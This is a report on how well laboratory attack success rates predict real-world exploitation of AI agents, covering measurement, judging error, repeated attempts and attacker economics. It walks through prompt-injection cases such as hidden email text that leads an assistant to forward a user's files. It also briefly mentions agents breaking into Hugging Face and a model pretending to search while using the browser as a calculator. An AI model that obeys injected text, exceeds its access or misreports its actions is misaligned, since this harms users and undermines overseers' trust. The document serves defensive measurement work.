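# How well laboratory attack success rates predict real-world exploitation of AI agents

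## AI agents, the attacks on them and what it means to predict exploitation

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a code shell or an email account. For example, an agent with a browser and a saved credit card can book a flight. Agents are worth attacking because an attacker who can steer one can use its tools. Developers and outside researchers therefore test agents by attacking them and publish the share of attacks that worked, called the attack success rate (ASR). Companies quote these rates when they release a new model, and journalists compare them. It is unclear how well the rates predict what happens when criminals attack agents in ordinary use.

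### How an agent works, and where attacks get in

An agent uses a language model in a loop to work toward a goal, whereas a language model on its own answers a query in one pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) break the loop into six steps in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. The agent starts with a system prompt from the developer and a prompt from the user. It may then fetch documents from a database, and it may reason about what to do next. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its parameters. Ordinary software executes the call. The result comes back as text and is added to everything the model has read so far, and the loop starts again.

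What a bad tool call can do depends on how much authority people have given the agent. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) sort agents into four levels, from systems that only recommend an action to systems that plan and act with little or no human approval. They point out that the same model can run in both a copilot and a fully autonomous agent, so testing the model alone will miss this difference in authority.

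The problem arises when the result of a tool call joins the agent's instructions. A conventional program has separate inputs for separate sources, but an agent, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever a stranger wrote on a web page in a single context memory. Developers put separators between these texts, but the model still processes them as one continuous sequence.

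David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why separators are not enough. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into an input such as a web form. Parameterised queries prevent it by guaranteeing that the database never runs the visitor's text as a command. They work because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, whether those are instructions or data. Training the model or marking a document as data can make the model less likely to act on instructions inside the document, but neither guarantees that it won't. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has.

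This is also why success rates make sense as a measure. Defences inside the model change how likely an attack is to succeed but don't remove the vulnerability, so a tester has to count how often attacks succeed rather than just check whether one is possible.

Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows text as an instruction when it should treat it as data. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent, usually to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the agent will later read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a file. The place where the text enters is called the injection surface. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for agents because the attacker needs no access to the victim's account, and the victim may have asked only for a summary.

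### An email assistant meets a hostile message

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) and a post that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 both illustrate the attack with an email assistant. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise ten unread messages. One looks like an ordinary enquiry from a supplier, but its sender has added a passage, invisible to the user, that asks the assistant to send the user's files to an outside address.

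The assistant has to read the tenth message to summarise it, so the model's context now holds the developer's rules, the user's request and ten emails, one of which contains something phrased like a request. The model may then write a summary, perhaps with a remark that one message looks odd, or it may produce a tool call that forwards the files. The mail software will execute that call because the agent is logged in as the user and has permission to send. The user then gets a summary and may not notice that the files were forwarded.

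Fooling the model is not always enough to steal data. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) recounts three conditions for such a theft listed by Simon Willison, the independent researcher who named prompt injection: the agent must have access to private data, read material that strangers could have written, and be able to send information out. An assistant that can read mail but has no way to send anything can follow a hostile message and still leak nothing. Companies also add safeguards around the model, such as a classifier that scans incoming content or a step requiring the user to approve an email before it goes out.

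### What the success rate counts

Suppose a tester builds 20 mock mailboxes, each with a different hostile message, and runs the assistant ten times on each. If the assistant forwards the files in ten of the 200 attempts, the attempt-level rate is 5%. The scenario-level rate is the share of mailboxes in which the attack worked at least once. It is 5% if all ten successes came from one mailbox and 50% if each came from a different one. Either rate could correctly be reported as "ASR", so a reader who saw only that label would not know which one it was.

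Real tests follow much the same pattern. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one, and the attack counts as a success if the agent completes the malicious one. Sending an innocuous email to a stranger therefore counts as much as stealing the user's five largest files, so NIST recommends looking at each task separately.

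### Laboratory successes, disclosed vulnerabilities and incidents

If a tester sends a hostile email to a mock mailbox full of invented files and the AI assistant forwards them, the attack is a laboratory success. A security researcher might send the same email to their own account on a commercial email assistant, see the files leave, and tell the company. The researcher has then disclosed a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone has demonstrated in a real product and reported, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. It becomes an incident when a thief sends the email to a stranger and the assistant forwards the stranger's files.

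People easily confuse these. Rijo's history calls EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let one crafted email pull data out, the "first industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection. But its severity score of 9.3 describes what the flaw allowed, not how many people lost data. Constantin's *AI agent security* (July 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including the browser agent Claude for Chrome, in four ways within ten days. Those were also researchers' demonstrations. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, can also reward showing that an attack is possible. OpenAI pays for a realistic attack path that could expose user data, even if nobody has lost any. The title of Fadilpašić's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (2026) could describe either a test on a researcher's machine or a crime.

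Some evidence falls between laboratory results and real-world incidents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. This shows that someone is trying to exploit agents, but it only becomes an incident when an agent pays.

An incident in this sense requires an outside attacker. Agents can also do harm without one, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That is a different problem, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses under alignment.

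### External validity

Predicting real incidents from laboratory attack success requires an inference, and how good that inference is depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the problem with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures indisputably describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about other patients, and the figures help with that only if they generalize to the wider population.

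Attack success rates have the same gap. They are also harder to predict from than cancer trial results, because attackers choose their attacks, change the ones that fail, and can read everything a developer publishes.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, shows this gap. It tested whether instructions planted in code comments could influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code. The attack was possible but very sensitive to context, and it worked much less well when it was embedded in larger applications. A success rate measured on the small examples would have been too high for those applications. Laboratory rates can also be too low, since a real attacker may try more often than the tester did, or study one product for longer.

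### Three things a rate might predict

External validity also depends on what a laboratory rate is used to predict. This could be how often exploitation will happen (frequency), which of two systems is safer (ranking), or which kinds of attack will appear (attack type). The evidence can be good for one of these and poor for another.

The frequency of exploitation is the hardest thing to predict from a laboratory test, because it also depends on exposure, meaning how often deployed agents encounter hostile content, which an attack success rate does not measure. For example, an assistant might handle a million tasks a month, with a laboratory rate of 2% that carries over perfectly to deployment. If one task in 100,000 involves a hostile message, the assistant encounters ten a month, and the expected number of exploitations is 0.2. If one task in 100 does, the expected number is 200.

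Exposure also changes over time. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". By August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for it. Exposure probably rose in those months, so the number of victims could have grown even while developers' published rates fell. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that this is a share of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Anthropic has said that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", which is a fair warning, but how much risk depends on exposure.

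Predicting which of two systems will be exploited more often is easier than predicting the rate for each. If both face the same hostile content equally often, exposure doesn't affect the comparison, and a test could get both rates wrong but still get the order right. Some encouraging evidence suggests that the order carries over from one set of attacks to another. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which attackers successfully attacked all 13 models at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way around.

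"System" can mean the model or the whole product. In Anthropic's November 2025 tests of its browser agent, an adaptive attacker, one that changes its attacks in response to the system, succeeded in 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against the older Claude Sonnet 4. Improved safeguards reduced the rate for Sonnet 4 to 2.0%, well below the rate for Opus 4.5 without them. Attack success rates also need to be counted in the same way before they can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues note that comparisons of these rates often make a mistake no sensible medical study would make, like comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

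It may be possible to predict attack types without a success rate. Greshake and colleagues listed ways to deliver an injection, including emails, code repositories and web pages with text that visitors cannot see. They left measuring success rates to future work because conversations with users vary so much. Three years later, Zscaler found hidden text of this kind on web pages.

OpenAI now searches for new attack types automatically. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success). The model found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI wants to fix such weaknesses before criminals discover them, which makes forecasts of exploitation hard to score. If the fix works, the attack never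 appears in the wild, and the record looks the same as if no criminal had ever thought of it.

### From first descriptions to routine reporting

According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". The data scientist Riley Goodside publicised it that September, and Willison named it prompt injection a day later. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. They tested it on mock applications with email, an address book and memory, and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, using local pages to avoid exposing the public to the attacks. Their prompts often worked on the first try, and they left in their spelling mistakes to show how little skill the attacks took. In August 2023 OWASP, which ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its first list for applications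 built on language models.

Developers began publishing regular figures later. NIST published attack success rates for an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, and Anthropic published rates for its browser agent in November 2025. In February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's description of the model's testing) broke the rates down by injection surface, number of attempts and safeguards. This detail was unusual, though VentureBeat exaggerated when it wrote that for years nobody had quantified the risk, since NIST had done so a year earlier. Without safeguards, all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, while a single attempt against an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

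Anthropic's system cards have since regularly covered prompt injection. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was more robust than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan. The browser result is impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. If attacks succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, a tester who drew 129 at random would see no successes about 7% of the time.

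## Measurement theory: what an attack success rate estimates

Saying that Claude Opus 5's true rate could be above zero means treating its 129 browser scenarios as a sample from something larger. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what that is. In their framework, a published rate is an estimate of the attack success probability, much as a poll is an estimate of how a country will vote.

### What defines the attack success probability

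This probability has a definite value only once three things are specified. The success criteria define which outcomes count as a successful attack. The goal distribution describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions cover attackers' knowledge, access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues call the combination a probabilistic threat model.

For an email assistant, an attack could count as successful if private data reaches an outside address. Seven attackers in ten might want tax records and the rest passwords, and each might be able to send five emails without seeing how the assistant responds. If more of them want passwords, or if each can send fifty emails, the probability of success can change even if the assistant does not. An attack success rate is therefore defined only for a given assistant under a given threat model.

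Nobody knows the distribution of criminals' goals, so testers approximate it with a list they write themselves. To decide whether each attack succeeded, they use a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another language model, all of which are imperfect judges. Running more trials reduces the random error in the attack success rate, but it doesn't correct the error from testing goals that no criminal has.

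Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate measures the probability it is meant to measure. Comparing a success rate for one attempt with a rate for a hundred attempts fails the first requirement, even if the judge makes no errors. If the judge misreads one agent's output more often than the other's, the comparison fails the second, even when successes are counted the same way for both. Repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer has trained a new model on a benchmark's contents, the new score and the old one no longer measure the same thing.

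Their running example is jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse), but the framework also applies to agents. They exempt much red teaming from the framework. For example, a tester who finds one way to make an assistant forward files has learned something useful without estimating a rate.

### One attempt compared with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking the model Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG, an established method, searches for text to add to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues' method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for their method.

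Huang's team took one response per request for GCG but 392 for their own method, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, so the success rate for their method is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts worked.

The effect of this is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

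1 − (1 − p)^K

A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Huang's method might still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the settings experiment on two Llama 2 models, this time collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. The one-attempt success rate stayed at roughly 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's output is), while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but they raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and 49 attempts are enough to make at least one success likely even when the chance on each attempt is small.

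In one experiment, sending Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests 50 times each, at high temperature and with no jailbreak, gave an attack success rate of 83%. In another team's study, the best of 17 published jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

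### Two agents with the same attempt-level rate

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but that chance varies across real scenarios, as it did across the mock mailboxes. Two agents can both have an attempt-level rate of 1% even if attacks on the first work 1% of the time in every scenario, while attacks on the second always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. The table adds a third agent that falls between them.

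| How the weakness is spread | One attempt per scenario | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | Scenarios broken within 100 attempts | Success rate in the weakest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attack works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 1% |
| One attack in ten works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One attack in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

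Which agent is safer depends on the attacker. An attacker who is limited to one scenario but can keep trying will probably succeed against the evenly weak agent within 100 attempts, and will nearly always fail against the agent with a single hole. An attacker who can choose the scenario and learns where the hole is will succeed against the second agent every time. But a single hole is easier for a developer to fix.

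A tester who runs each of 100 scenarios once can't tell these two agents apart, since both should produce about one success. Rerunning whichever attack worked would quickly distinguish them. A scenario-level rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts per scenario, and it is most useful alongside the attempt-level rate. Anthropic reported both rates for Claude Opus 4.8's browser tests, which according to VentureBeat used 129 environments with ten attempts at each.

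Published figures suggest that real agents fall somewhere in the middle, and that some scenarios resist many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth attempt. In NIST's agent tests, 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas equal vulnerability would have raised it to almost 100%.

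Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict how likely repeated attempts are to succeed. The obvious method, measuring each request's success rate in a small test and putting it into the formula, is inaccurate when successes are rare. A request that works once in 500 tries on average has about an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 tries. The tester would then record it as safe, even though it would probably work at least once in 1,000 tries.

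Feng and colleagues instead fit a curve (a Beta distribution) to the success probabilities of all the requests together, which allows for some of the zeros being small numbers in disguise. The share of requests that have held out so far then shrinks in a regular way as the attempts increase from n to N:

share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^a

The exponent a comes from the fitted curve. If all of the first 100 attempts fail on 40% of requests and a is 0.4, all 1,000 attempts will fail on about 16%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

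Allowing more attempts can also change which attack has the higher success rate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, crude random alterations of the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than adversarial text written by a specially trained model. By the fifteenth attempt the random alterations had the higher success rate, and at 1,000 attempts the rates were 93% and 75%. A ranking based on single attempts would have led defenders to prioritize the attack that is less effective when attackers can keep trying.

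These predictions assume that attempts are independent and that the underlying process doesn't change. An attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the curve predicts, while one whose account is blocked after the third suspicious email will succeed less often. Feng and colleagues also warn that the curve was fitted to the requests they tested and may change with a different set.

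### Mistakes about which attacks worked

An attack success rate can be invalid before anyone judges a response, because the test requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak benchmark of 160 requests that were all supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Of its ten requests about political activities, they found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions.

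Judges make mistakes as well. Let α be the true attack success probability. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then:

E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose 1% of attack attempts succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would be respectable. In 10,000 attempts, the judge counts 95 of the 100 real successes, but it also counts 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The tester reports a success rate of 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the 293 reported successes are false positives. A defence that stopped every attack would only lower the reported rate to 2%.

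False positives matter more as real successes get rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge's errors are independent, a false positive rate of 2% will make a perfectly secure agent appear to fail in 87% of scenarios after 100 attempts at each.

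A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which solves the formula for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Putting in a measured success rate of 2.93%, a false positive rate (FPR) of 2% and a true positive rate of 95% gives back a true success rate of 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the FPR. A tester who believed the FPR was 2.5% would get less than 0.5%, and one who believed it was 3% would get a negative number.

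A reported rate of zero is harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated judges of agents that handle transactions, shows that no reweighting can correct it, because a judge that misses every success also reports zero. The tester needs labels from people. When successes are rare, checking every attack the judge flagged takes little work, but finding the successes it missed requires reviewing a sample of the apparent failures. Success is easier to verify in agent tests, where ordinary software can often check whether a file left the mock mailbox, than in chat tests, where deciding whether an answer is harmful is much less clear-cut.

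If a judge makes different errors on different systems, the measured attack success rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, giving an expected measured rate of 46%. On the other, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, giving 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting judge accuracy separately for each system tested.

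Researchers often don't say what the judge should look for. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model, and 23 gave none. Some papers fell into more than one group.

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges from this literature on identical responses to GCG attacks on two older Llama models. A human annotator found that 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% of those on Llama 3 had succeeded, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama 2, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, but the difference was not significant after correction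 for multiple comparisons. The rate also depended on the cutoff for success. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% if a score of 3 counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

The human labels came from one person, so they don't settle which judge was right. But all eight judges rated an attack that disables refusals inside the model far more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A comparison can be correct despite a poor judge when the gap is that large, but may not be when the gap is only two or three points, as it often is between leading agents.

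### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers a tiny part of what a deployed model will read. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures among tens of thousands of queries from tests of a few hundred. They use how close each test query comes to causing a failure. They measure this by the query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would show the unwanted behaviour if it answered that query repeatedly. The model may refuse two queries in the test even though one would succeed once in 100 tries and the other once in a million.

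They estimate each query's elicitation probability p and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then plot only the ten highest scores against their rarity, on a logarithmic scale. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, gives some reason to expect these points to fall on a straight line. Extending the line from the worst query in 1,000 to the worst in 100,000 gives a forecast for queries that nobody has tested.

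The forecast covers both the worst query and the probability of at least one failure across a whole deployment. That probability can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues validated the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could forecast from a small subset and check the forecast against the rest. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a remote risk from a serious one, but a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of these experiments measured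 the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is quicker to compute than the probability that a whole answer would help someone.

The largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, whereas real models handle billions of queries a day. More importantly, the test queries and the simulated deployment queries always came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

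The extrapolation fails when the kind of input changes, because the line describes the dangerous end of only one distribution. If a tester fits it to 900 hostile emails and attackers then switch to calendar invitations, the emails contain no information about how dangerous the worst invitations are. The extrapolation can also fail without any change in the inputs. If one message in 100,000 is of a kind that always works, a random sample of 900 messages will miss that kind 99% of the time, and the line will be fitted as if it did not exist. Once attackers discover that kind of message, they will send it more often.

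Later work supports treating these probabilities as properties of a model and a set of inputs together. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by a fixed random procedure, which makes the distribution explicit and reproducible. They then estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. If 10% of prompts pass a first severity threshold, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the final event has a probability of one in 1,000, but each stage only requires finding events that occur one time in ten. They tested this on excessively long and repetitive outputs and found that the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. They describe the estimates as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

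OpenAI tested whether it could predict a model's misbehaviour before release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, had an unreleased model write the next response, and measured how often that model misbehaved, for example by producing disallowed content or deceiving the user. It then compared these rates with those after release. When a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts are good for finding failures, but here they poorly predicted whether failures would become more common.

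The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's misbehaviour no better than the simple assumption that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It also underestimated the rate of one behaviour, using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Using public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones had a smaller effect, raising the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

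That is encouraging for forecasting how a model will treat ordinary users, whose requests change gradually, but less so for forecasting attacks.

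## Base rates and incentives: why workable attacks often go unused

Attacks are harder to forecast than ordinary requests because attackers choose whether to attack and whom to target. Estimating harm therefore requires the exposure and the average loss as well as the success rate.

### Expected harm as a product

For one agent product over one month, these quantities multiply:

expected harm = S × e × m × p × L

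S is the number of sessions, meaning tasks that users give the agent, and e is exposure, the share of sessions in which the agent meets hostile content. The variable m is the share of that content aimed at something the agent can do. A hidden request for a cryptocurrency payment, for instance, is harmless if the agent has no wallet. The success rate p applies only to content aimed at something the agent can do, and L is the average loss per success. The equation assumes at most one attempt per session.

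Suppose an agent handles 10 million sessions a month and one in 10,000, or 1,000 sessions, contains hostile content. If 20% of that content targets something the agent can do, attackers get 200 viable attempts. At a 2% success rate, four succeed. If each successful attack costs the victim $500 on average, the expected loss is $2,000 a month. All of these numbers are assumptions. The table varies the exposure and the success rate and keeps the rest fixed.

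| Assumed exposure | Sessions with hostile content | Expected monthly loss at 2% success | Expected monthly loss at 0.2% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session in 1,000,000 | 10 | $20 | $2 |
| One session in 10,000 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| One session in 100 | 100,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

Cutting the attack success rate from 2% to 0.2% divides the expected loss by ten, while moving from the lowest exposure to the highest multiplies it by 10,000. An agent with a 0.2% rate and the highest exposure to hostile pages can therefore have ten times the expected loss of an agent with a 2% rate and the middle exposure. Someone outside the company that runs an agent may well be unsure of its exposure across a range this wide, since the company's own logs are the most direct record of what the agent reads.

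Measuring the success rate more accurately does little to narrow the range. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is a factor of 100 for exposure, 10 for the loss per success, 3 for the share of content that fits the agent, and 2 for the success rate (again, assumed numbers). If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, so the typical error for the product is a factor of about 202. Learning the success rate exactly would only reduce that to about 193.

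### Attackers need to make a profit

The success rate and the exposure, treated separately so far, are related because attackers are more likely to attack when an attack is profitable.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why so few of the world's roughly two billion internet users came to harm. People reused passwords, ignored warnings and put off updates, yet by the estimates they cite, criminals hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year. The figure should have been far higher if everyone were only as secure as their weakest link.

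Their answer is that the weakest-link rule fits an attacker who wants one particular victim and can try one method after another until something works. A thief who will take anyone's money picks a method, uses it on a whole population and earns the average result. In slightly simplified notation:

profit = (1 − f) × Σ(pᵢ × Gᵢ) − C

Here pᵢ is the chance that the method works on user i, Gᵢ is what the thief would gain from that user, and the sum runs over everyone attacked. C is the cost of attacking them all, and f is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than those accounts are worth. These people are therefore mostly safe, because too few others do the same to make the attack profitable.

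An injection that works perfectly in a laboratory can go unused for the same reason. Suppose it always succeeds against agents connected to a certain calendar tool, but only one user in 100,000 has connected that tool. A thief who sends the injection to everyone will waste nearly every message.

The profit condition also gives a break-even success rate. Suppose an attacker spends $100 planting hidden text on websites, agents read it in 10,000 sessions, 20% of those agents can do what it asks, and each success earns $5. These numbers are also assumed. The attack breaks even when

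p = C / (N × m × G) = 100 / (10,000 × 0.2 × 5) = 1%

where N is the number of sessions reached and G the gain per success. At a success rate of 2% the attacker makes a profit of $100. At 0.2% the attacker loses $80 and has no reason to try again. In that case a tenfold cut in the success rate would reduce harm by much more than ten times, because the attempts would stop as well.

Wider deployment can make the same attack worth running. If ten times as many agents visit the same websites, the attack reaches 100,000 sessions for the same $100, and the break-even success rate falls to 0.1%. An attack that works 0.2% of the time then becomes profitable, even though the agents are no easier to fool and the developer's published success rate may not have changed.

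Even cheap attacks cost something. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if any attack were free, criminals would aim it at everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. He separates scalable attacks, such as phishing emails, whose cost barely grows with the number of people attacked, from attacks that need work on each victim. Most kinds of attack need that work, which is profitable only if the attacker can pick out good victims in advance.

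Profitable victims are hard to pick out when they are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, they must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that, after decades of research and millions of examples, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common among women who have cancer than among those who don't.

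The thief then has to turn access into money, which Herley considers the harder part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly, and mules are scarcer than stolen passwords. Agents may weaken this obstacle, because an agent that can send cryptocurrency can make an irreversible payment itself. But a thief who gets only files from an agent still has to sell them.

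Florêncio and Herley's models leave out attackers who know their victim, want revenge or fame, or work for a state. A spy who wants one ministry's files will make many attempts, so for that ministry the scenario-level rate matters more than the attempt-level rate. Some thieves also choose their victims individually, but *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that they need victims whose wealth is visible from outside and far above average. A company treasurer's agent might be worth attacking this way, but most people's agents wouldn't be.

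### Attackers prefer simple methods

Incentives also affect which methods attackers use. Much research on attacking machine learning, including the GCG jailbreak, relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which developers of commercial agents usually keep secret. Attackers can sometimes compute gradients on an open model instead and hope that the resulting attack also works on the commercial one.

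Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research and practice had diverged. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarises their work as a collaboration between academics and industry that could not identify any real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the point to intrusion detectors, which watch a company's network for break-ins. It reports the group's view that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor the ability to query it. A high laboratory success rate for a gradient attack can therefore be accurate even though criminals don't use the attack.

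This evidence has two weaknesses. An attacker who evades a detector may leave no record, so the most skilled attackers are the least likely to appear in the data. Intrusion detectors also run inside companies, where outsiders can't practise on them, whereas anyone can open an account with a commercial agent and test injections on it repeatedly. Criminals can therefore search for working attacks by trial and error, without computing gradients. Simple attacks, such as the random alterations that Feng and colleagues tested, can also be strong.

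### How many software flaws attackers exploit

Ordinary software is a good place to test these ideas because it has decades of records. Flaws in published software receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Several organisations track which of these entries, known as CVEs, attackers go on to use.

The security company Root Evidence (2026) examined 253,912 CVEs published between January 2018 and mid-July 2026 and found confirmed exploitation of 3,769, or 1.48%. The share stayed below 2.2% for CVEs published in any full year of that period, even though the number published annually grew two and a half times. An earlier study, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), found exploitation activity for 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs, or 6.4%.

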